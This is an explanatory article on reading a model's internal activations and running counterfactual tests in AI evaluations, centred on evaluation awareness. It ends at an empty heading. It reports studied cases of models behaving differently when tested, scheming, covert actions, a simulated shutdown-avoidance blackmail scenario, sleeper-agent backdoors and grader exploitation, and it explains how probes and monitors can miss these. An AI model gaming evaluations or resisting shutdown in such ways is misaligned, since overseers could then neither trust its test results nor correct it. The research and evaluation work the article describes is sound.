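# Using internal model signals and counterfactual tests in AI evaluation

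## What is an internal signal, and why would an evaluation need one?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and outside auditors and government institutes run them to check developers' claims. The evaluator usually sends the model some inputs, collects its outputs and scores them, for example by the share of exam questions the model answered correctly or the share of dangerous requests it refused. Such a score is an output-based measure, because it depends only on the model's responses and actions.

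An internal signal is a measurement of the long calculation a model does between its input and its output, rather than of the output. A person with the right access can record numbers from the middle of that calculation.

Interest in such measurements has grown because results from tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evaluation gap". It also reports that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. A model that can do this might behave well only in tests, and a good test score would not distinguish it from a model that also behaves well in real use.

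### From a prompt to a reply

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and let it write the second. This prompt can illustrate how a language model works.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a fixed table. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each list twice. Its attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "it" can pick up something about the carrot. Its feed-forward step then works on each token's list separately. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list that reaches layer $\ell$, the layer passes on

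$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ and $f_\ell$ are the additions from attention and from the feed-forward step. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token.

The open model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so it produces 131,072 numbers for one token and about 2.6 million for a twenty-token prompt. An evaluator with access to the activations can save any of these numbers, but they are unlabeled. Learning something about the model from them takes a reading method, such as a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations). Researchers often take their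 readings at the last token of the prompt because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the last position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

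Suppose the second line so far reads "His hunger was like a starving", and only three words could come next, with logits of 2 for "rabbit", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "mouse". The formula gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Someone who reads the finished couplet sees "rabbit" and can't tell that "mouse" had a 9% chance. The probabilities therefore contain more information than the text, but only about the next token.

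Many current models write out pages of reasoning before they give a final answer. This text is part of the model's output rather than a view of its internals. The model produces it the same way it produces the answer, one sampled token at a time, and a developer can train a model to write different reasoning just as they can train it to give different answers. Written reasoning is still valuable evidence, and it can affect the answer because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. But it may leave out things that shaped the answer. Customers often do not see the original reasoning, because some developers show them a summary instead. In one experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs that the model had recognised a test in 5.1% of the raw reasoning texts, compared with 2.6% of the summaries.

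### Three kinds of access

What an evaluator can record depends on what access the developer allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of access to AI models using standard terms from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator can only choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as token probabilities or a few activations. With white-box access, the evaluator has full access to the model, including the weights (the fixed numbers that training produced), all activations and the gradients (which measure how much a result would shift if a number inside the model changed slightly), and can also fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper also adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers material about the model, such as documentation, source code and training data.

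The meaning of "grey-box" varies. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to server logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not to the model's internals. An auditor with that access could reconstruct an incident in detail but couldn't read any activations. Here, "grey-box" always refers to internal values. Access can also be graded more finely. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) starts with reply text, then moves to word probabilities and then through the hidden layers one by one.

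### Observation and intervention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their couplet in two different ways. They first took the activation at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line, and passed it through a natural language autoencoder, a trained system that describes activations in words. The description mentioned a rabbit. This step was an observation because they recorded a signal without intervening on the model.

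Such an observation doesn't show whether the rabbit had any part in producing the rhyme. To test this, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, took the difference between them and added it to the model's own activation at the line break. Adding or removing a direction in a model's activations while it runs is called steering. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). This shows that something in that activation affects the rhyme, but it is much weaker evidence that the description had captured the whole plan.

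An intervention becomes a counterfactual test when the experimenter changes one thing, reruns the model and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. The experimenter can change the prompt, the written reasoning or the activations. Anyone with black-box access can reword a prompt. Editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from the altered text takes more than standard black-box access, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out. Steering, which changes the activations, needs either white-box access or a developer willing to run it for the evaluator.

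The two approaches can give different results for the same signal. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched six open models for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they announced a real user or an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the direction distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect separation). Benchmark questions and users' messages also differ in subject and style, which may account for part of this separation. Prompt by prompt, however, the rank correlation between the reading and whether the model's text mentioned a test stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models the direction did no better than a random one.

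When they then steered four of the models, pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the score for mentioning a test by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering alone would have suggested that the direction controlled what the models wrote, even though the correlations suggested it was irrelevant. The most likely explanation is that a large artificial push can produce an effect that the signal does not produce at its ordinary strength. Steering results may therefore overstate a direction's usual effect on a model.

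### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This means that the model's computation distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and it doesn't imply consciousness. It helps to separate this recognition from any change in behaviour, because a model might recognise a test and behave no differently. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, includes both in its definition.

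A model's recognition that a situation looks like a test is stated if the model writes it down, usually in its reasoning, and unstated if only an internal state reflects it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulated scenario in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some runs, Claude did not blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about a test, yet the autoencoder's description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

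Stated awareness is much easier to count, and developers regularly publish the rate, but a change in that rate is hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, which on its own would suggest that the newer model noticed evaluations less often. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified the evaluation 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Asking doesn't settle the matter either, because the question is a new input and may prompt a recognition that was absent while the model was working.

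Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning would not necessarily stop the model from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add a type of annotation to their code more often in tests than in use. They resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The main model still added the annotation more often in tests, by 7 percentage points, and the gap in a smaller replication was 65 points. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that the difference can persist without being mentioned, but not how common this is.

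Suppose two models each work through 200 simulated office tasks in which they make a serious error and could easily hide it. Each reports the error 196 times, a score of 98%. In model A, the activations during these tasks look much like those during real office work. In model B, they contain a strong signal that appears in tests and almost never in real work. B may report errors everywhere, or only when it has recognised a test. Both explanations predict 98%, so the score doesn't favour either, and running 20,000 tasks of the same sort wouldn't change that.

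The internal signal only identifies a possibility that the score could not exclude, and it does not prove anything against model B. Evidence so far is mixed on whether recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions nearly twice as often once they had removed its reasoning about being evaluated. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on open models in which inserting or removing such reasoning had small effects at most.

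Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give the problem a formal shape. Let $P_T$ be the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts and $P_D$ its rate in contexts like ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

They prove that an average over both contexts cannot reveal the differential. Suppose one model always behaves well in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. On an even mix of contexts, each scores 0.5, but the differential is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. A benchmark made up entirely of test-like items is even worse, since it provides no estimate of $P_D$. In their numerical example, a model schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's intentions, in 5% of test runs, which is below the ceiling of 10%. If the test setting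 suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%.

### The case for judging by behaviour

Vishwarupe and colleagues put behaviour first and do not demand access to activations, because "safety claims turn on what the model does". An internal sign that a model recognises a test is evidence about how it represents its situation, but it matters to a safety claim only if it predicts or explains a difference in behaviour. They also worry that if audits centred on internal evidence, outside auditors could do nothing without the cooperation of the company they were auditing. Their method gives the model the same task in test-like and deployment-like contexts and compares the results, which requires only black-box access.

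The weakness of the methods for reading internal signals also supports the skeptics' case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a reading of evaluation awareness against the truth, because a model's beliefs can't be observed. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to emit a known marker when it recognised a test, and none of the reading methods they tried could reliably predict the marker.

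The disagreement is about whether an auditor can build a context that the model treats as real. If so, the auditor can measure the difference in behaviour directly by comparing contexts, and activations are helpful but not necessary. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a model may notice features that human raters miss, and that the safety claim must remain undetermined where no defensible stand-in for ordinary use exists. Casper and colleagues stress a second limit of black-box testing. A model accepts so many possible inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, so they miss rare failures even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

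Steering can help address the missing context. Apollo Research, which would benefit from the access it recommends, cites tests in which Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in two of its models. Certain kinds of misaligned behaviour then increased somewhat. Such tests still measure behaviour, so an auditor who accepts behaviour as the primary evidence could still need access to the model's internals to obtain it.

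## How are signals read from inside a model?

Auditors have tried six main ways of interpreting a model's activations. The simplest returns one score per activation, and the most elaborate returns several paragraphs of text.

### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sigmoid function to squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1:

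$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training on labelled examples. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built a probe for evaluation awareness in the usual way, using 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 messages that people had sent to a chatbot. Devbunova ran the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all of them and saved the last token's activation at ten layers. For each layer, logistic regression then found the weights that best separated the two groups.

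A simpler version skips the fitting. The researcher averages the activations from prompts that have the property, averages those from prompts that lack it, and subtracts:

$$u = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The score of a new activation is its dot product with this difference of means, $u^\top h$. The contrasting prompts can be very crude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of their directions came from a short exchange in which a human asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous and the assistant replies yes or no. Directions of this kind separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two groups of activations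 were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Naturally occurring behaviours may be harder to separate this way.

For example, an auditor wants a probe for "this is a test" in an invented model whose activations contain only two numbers. The auditor writes two versions of each of three tasks, one introduced as a benchmark item and the other as a user's request.

| Task | Framed as a test | Framed as a real request |
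|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Translate a letter | (5, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Fix a function | (4, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (1, 1) |

The difference of the means is (3, 1), so the score of any activation is three times its first number plus its second. The test prompts score 10, 17 and 15, with a mean of 14, and the real requests score 5, 1 and 6, with a mean of 4. Halfway between the means is 9, which can serve as the threshold. A new prompt with the activation (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 + 2 = 11, which is above the threshold, so it is classified as "test". With $w$ = (3, 1) and $b$ = −9, the sigmoid formula gives 0.88 for this activation, but this should not be read as an 88% probability because nobody fitted the scale.

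Now suppose a student pastes a multiple-choice question from their homework, and the activation is (4, 1). The score is 13, so the probe classifies this as a test with even higher confidence. Perhaps the first number rises whenever a prompt is laid out like an exam, whoever sent it, but we couldn't tell that from the arithmetic.

Devbunova found this problem. When a language model rewrote ordinary users' messages in benchmark format, the probe at layer 24 classified 94.5% of them as tests, and it classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests. Devbunova then trained a second probe on data in which tests and ordinary messages each appeared in both formats. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational tests. This fix may be incomplete, because the prompts used to check the second probe came from the same four datasets as its training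 prompts, and it could have learned to recognise the datasets. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two well-known safety benchmarks, as a test.

Heidari and colleagues matched their prompts more closely by keeping the task the same within each pair, which helps, but they still had to choose how to word the framing. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting real use, and added them to identical tasks to build 36 directions for each of ten open models. Two directions built with the same wording from different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). With different wordings, the similarity fell to 0.37.

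A ranking of models based on one set of contrast prompts deserves very little trust, because the wording of the prompts can reverse the result. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, one wording made evaluation awareness appear to rise steeply with size (a correlation of 0.94) and another made it appear to fall (−0.82). Two published studies disagree about the trend, and both of their results fall within the range Noël could produce by changing the wording. Which model was tested accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Adding more test items would barely make the comparison more reliable, but averaging over many wordings would help considerably.

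An easy safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its accuracy reflects its own flexibility rather than anything about the model. This check would not have caught the formatting problem, because the activations did contain information about formatting.

### The logit lens

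A model computes its final logits by multiplying the last activation by a fixed matrix, $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The result is a ranked list of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence "A B C A B". The token "C" might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer. This method takes the least compute because it requires no training.

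The logit lens can fail in the middle layers, which may store information in a format quite unlike the one that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ decodes. A variant, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. This makes the word lists cleaner, but it also pulls them towards the final answer and can hide intermediate steps. The newer Jacobian lens measures how small changes at one layer shift the final layer's activations, at the same token and later ones, averaged over many prompts. It uses this average to list words that an activation tends to promote at some point, rather than only as the next word. According to Barez and colleagues, it is most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Its readings are noisy in earlier layers and mostly repeat the output in later ones.

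All three lenses return single tokens. If the model is representing "photoperiodism", the auditor may see only "photo" and think of cameras.

The lens shows nothing of interest at most positions in a text, so auditors filter the positions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a set of test models by implanting behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. They ran the lens at layer 50 on 50 general-purpose prompts and kept only the positions where the intermediate prediction differed enough from the final one. Where the two predictions agree, the lens adds little to the text the auditor already has.

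### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property its designer chose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to list everything an activation contains. It rests on the hypothesis that an activation is approximately a sum of a few directions, each standing for one concept, drawn from a very large dictionary. An encoder works out how strongly each dictionary entry, or feature, is present, and a decoder adds the features back together:

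$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. For the middle layers, Barez and colleagues report that researchers usually make the dictionary four to eight times as long as the activation, which for an activation of 4,096 numbers means between 16,384 and 32,768 features.

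Training needs no labels, but the resulting features have no names. A person or a language model has to choose a name, such as "deception" for feature 8,112, by looking at the texts on which the feature is most active and guessing what they have in common. Sheshadri and colleagues took the 50 strongest features at each token and then had a language model discard positions where those features shared no theme, which adds a second judgement.

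The dictionary can also miss things. The penalty shrinks the values of features that are clearly present, a fault that later designs avoid by keeping only the $k$ largest values. A specific feature can absorb a general one, so an auditor watching a general feature for lying might see it stay at zero while a narrower feature for lying about money activates. The reconstruction is also never complete, and anyone who reads only the features cannot see what it leaves out. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured a normalised squared error of 0.21 for a published SAE for Gemma-2-9B, where 0 would be perfect.

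The features in the dictionary depend heavily on the text used to train it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a feature for refusing requests, identified in chat-formatted data, failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a related gap in a model trained to exploit the known biases of an automatic grader. Their SAE, trained on generic text, had features for individual habits such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that tied the habits together, which an auditor would most want to know.

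### Activation oracles

An activation oracle lets the auditor ask about an activation in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds one saved activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

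$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The scaling gives the added list the same length as the one already there, so activations from different layers arrive at a comparable strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on three kinds of data. Some questions were about the instructions a model had received, such as the tone it was told to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions converted from existing classification datasets. The rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations, a task that needs no labels and works with any text. About a million examples were enough. Training took 10 hours of GPU time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours, on a somewhat newer chip, for one with 70 billion. They could use the oracle on fine-tuned versions of the same model without retraining the oracle.

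The oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty, so it usually answers even when the activation doesn't contain the answer. It can build a plausible answer from the question alone. When asked why a model had answered a query about electronic locks as it did, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained some oracles on a single narrow dataset, found that rewording a question moved the scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Donnelly and colleagues guarded against some of these problems when they asked whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". They asked with the two options in both orders, at three depths in the model, and compared the logits of the two words.

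*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a subtler failure, which it calls text inversion, where the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers from that text. Its answer may be correct, but the auditor could have got it by reading the transcript. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave the models only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for details that were not in the prompt, such as the person's favourite food or sport. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So the oracles extracted some information that was not in the text, but not much. The scores may be low partly because the fine-tuned models' own knowledge of the biographies was fragile.

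An oracle can also fail to report a concept that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts in a fine-tuned oracle. A reply that mentions nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that nothing suspicious is present.

### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) does away with the question. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one being read, sees nothing but those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the error

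$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $z$ is the description and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Nobody has to know what the activation really means, because a description counts as good if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

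Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their reconstructor reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text. The descriptions keep the style of those summaries and may keep some of Opus's assumptions. The worry that the two models might develop a private code has less support so far, because paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

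The more serious problem is that the NLA makes up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, its output wrongly stated that the text cited the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. False claims about the input text were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers use these patterns to decide which claims to believe.

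But they could only establish the patterns for claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the patterns also hold for the kind of claim an auditor cares about, such as "the model suspects a test". *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which tests NLAs started from plausible and implausible guesses about a text, faces the same difficulty. It avoids calling even a guess about dogs "false" when the text is a baking recipe, because nobody has the true explanation of the model's computation to compare it with.

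Compute requirements also limit the method. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The auditor therefore has to choose which tokens to read and may miss the relevant ones. In the simulated blackmail scenario, the researchers sampled 50 tokens at random from each response, and the NLA showed evaluation awareness less often than the model's written text did. The passage where the model mentioned a test was a small part of a long response, and even the tokens right beside it often gave no sign of awareness.

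The layer an NLA reads also affects its descriptions. For the model that exploited its grader, an NLA just before the midpoint produced descriptions that connected the model's habits with the grader. Descriptions from an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits but not the grader.

### Gradient attribution

Gradient attribution starts from an output and works backwards. The auditor picks a number that summarises the decision, such as the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and calculates its gradient with respect to each input or internal feature:

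$$g_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\left(\text{logit}_{\text{yes}} - \text{logit}_{\text{no}}\right)$$

If $g_i$ is 2, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the difference by about 0.02. Sorting the inputs by the size of $g_i$ shows which ones the decision is most sensitive to.

*Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, compared this with the other kinds of reading on 720 small models. Each model had learned a hidden rule that used between one and four of the ten fields in a description to answer yes or no. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging was on and the estimated risk. The researchers also trained some of the models to give a confident but false account of their rule.

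The gradients reflected which fields decided the answer. The logit lens and the SAE features mostly reflected which field was in view and its value, which was true information about the model but didn't help find the rule. Gradients therefore gave auditors a small advantage when the models' own explanations were missing or false. However, these models had simple planted rules, and real decisions seldom come with ten labelled fields.

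A gradient also describes only the effect of a tiny change, so it can be close to zero for an input even when removing that input entirely would change the output a lot. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which gradient maps highlighted inputs that the model was insensitive to, and in which different attribution methods disagreed about the same input. Because the auditor has to know which output to start from, the method is better suited to explaining a known decision than to searching for an unknown one.

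### Data, access and retraining

The methods make very different demands on an auditor.

| Method | Labels or other guidance | Needed to take a reading | Work for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Examples with and without the property | Activations | New examples run through the model, new weights, new choice of layer |
| Logit lens | None | Activations and the output matrix | None |
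| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, but each feature needs a name | Activations | A new dictionary for each layer |
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers, plus ordinary text | Activations | Fine-tune a copy of the model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Summaries to start from | Activations | Train two copies of the model for one layer |
| Gradient attribution | A chosen output | Gradients | None |

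Saved activations are enough to use most of these tools, but not always to build them. Oracles and NLAs usually start as copies of the model under study, so building them requires its weights. Barez and colleagues note that starting from a different model usually works less well. An outside auditor without the weights would probably have to rely on a tool the developer had trained. Researchers have published ready-made SAEs for a few open models, including Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

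A probe or SAE trained on one checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) works less well on a later one, which may represent the same concept in a different direction. An auditor who has tested a probe on one version of a model therefore needs to test it again on the next. Oracles hold up better across fine-tuned versions, and NLAs appear to as well, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully.

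### Information the model does not use

Even if a probe avoids these traps and tracks the property it is meant to track, that property may have no influence on what the model does. Activations contain information from earlier steps that no later layer uses, and a probe can read that information as easily as any other.

Tiwari and colleagues measured how much the features a probe relies on can differ from those that affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they ranked the model's features twice, once by how closely each one aligned with an existing probe for truth and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it, as measured by gradients. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that were high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of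 statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the answer on 6%, and removing random ones changed it on 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features moved the probe's score the most, so an auditor watching that score would have seen a large shift while most answers stayed the same.

This result comes from one probe on one model, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied relations between a concept and its parent category. In Qwen3 14B, a linear method could often recover the parent, but the directions it found only weakly affected which word the model predicted.

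*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes decodability as necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. If so, a probe that fails to find a property would rule out a causal role for it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) casts doubt on that. In image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from activations that no longer affected the answer. The middle layers may have held the count in a form too complicated for the probes. Decodability could then still be necessary for a causal role, but an auditor could not rule out that role just because a probe found nothing.

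How much we need to understand the mechanism behind a signal depends on what the signal is used for. Barez and colleagues argue that a detector of dangerous behaviour needs only a reliable sign, as with the sleeper agents, and not an account of the mechanism. That is reasonable as long as the sign continues to accompany the behaviour. If the sign plays no part in producing the behaviour, there is less reason to expect this in untested situations.

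Tools that produce text have the same problem, even though a sentence could in principle state a cause. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a specific edit to a prompt was known to change a model's behaviour, and checked whether NLA descriptions identified the cause. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the thing the edit targeted and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one led to the other in only 0.6% of cases.

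## How does a counterfactual test show what caused a behaviour?

When a description of an activation mentions both a suspected cause and a behaviour, we still don't know whether one led to the other. To find out with a counterfactual test, the experimenter runs the model many times as it is and many times with one thing changed. Everything else stays the same, including the tools, the sampling settings and the rule for deciding whether the behaviour occurred. If the behaviour occurs at a rate of $r_0$ before the change and $r_1$ after it, the effect of the change is

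$$\Delta = r_1 - r_0$$

The test compares rates because a model picks its words at random, so two runs can differ even when nothing has changed.

Karvonen and colleagues, who test explanations by editing prompts, noticed that the open model Gemma-3-27B often misread a short function called randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. Renaming lowered the error rate from 87% to 3%, or by about 83 percentage points, so the original names caused most of the errors. The test doesn't show how the names had this effect inside the model, or whether they would have it in other code.

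An experimenter has to suspect a cause before testing it, so *Model Incrimination*, which investigates concerning behaviour in six simulated settings, starts by generating hypotheses. For example, an action that looks malicious may come from confusion, and the two explanations predict different results when the experimenter clarifies the situation.

### How many runs are enough?

With $n$ independent runs in each condition, an approximate 95% interval for the effect is

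$$\Delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{n} + \frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n}}$$

If both rates are near one half and $n$ is 30, the square root is about 0.13 and the interval extends 25 points in each direction. A rise from 45% to 60% would be compatible with no effect. With 300 runs per condition, the interval shrinks to about 8 points each way, and the same rise would be convincing. Distinguishing an effect of 5 points from zero would take about 770 runs per condition. The renaming result is still distinguishable from zero with 30 runs per condition, since its interval is about 14 points each way, although the formula is rough for rates this close to 0 or 1.

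The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of edits tested. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. If it tried 15 edits that had no effect and accepted any result outside the 95% interval, it would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce this risk, they count an edit as effective only if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it moves the rate by at most 15. They leave the edits in between out of their dataset. A difference of 50 points is almost four standard errors when the rate is near one half, so an edit with no effect would produce one that large only about once in several thousand tests.

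Running one scenario more times also can't replace testing more scenarios. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* steered a model between representations of an automated grader and a human evaluator. Steering towards the automated grader made the model behave worse in simulated murder and corporate espionage scenarios, but slightly better in a blackmail scenario. Thousands of runs of the blackmail scenario alone would have measured the effect there very precisely, but would have been misleading about the other two.

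### Changing the prompt

Prompt edits need only black-box access to the model. The experimenter writes two versions of a prompt that differ in the suspected cause, samples responses to both, and has a person or another model score them, ideally without telling the scorer which version produced each response.

The result of a counterfactual test can depend on how the edit is worded. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to emit a marker when it recognises a test, then checked the model by editing its prompts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model emitted the marker in 99.7% of responses. Adding a statement that the interaction was not an evaluation cut this to 0.1%, but a statement that the model was in deployment cut it only to 98.3%. An auditor who had tried only the second statement would have concluded that the marker had almost nothing to do with recognising tests.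 Donnelly and colleagues point out that the two statements aren't equivalent, because someone can evaluate a deployed model.

Sometimes the direction of an effect alone is evidence against an explanation. *Value Leakage* reports that models' own values bias their answers. One possible explanation is that the models have silently recognised an experiment. If so, telling them outright that they are in an evaluation should leave the bias unchanged or strengthen it. An explicit note instead made the models mention evaluation more often and greatly reduced the bias. This is decent evidence against that explanation, but weaker evidence about the effect of recognition by itself, since the note may also have hinted that somebody would check the answers for fairness.

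### Changing the written reasoning

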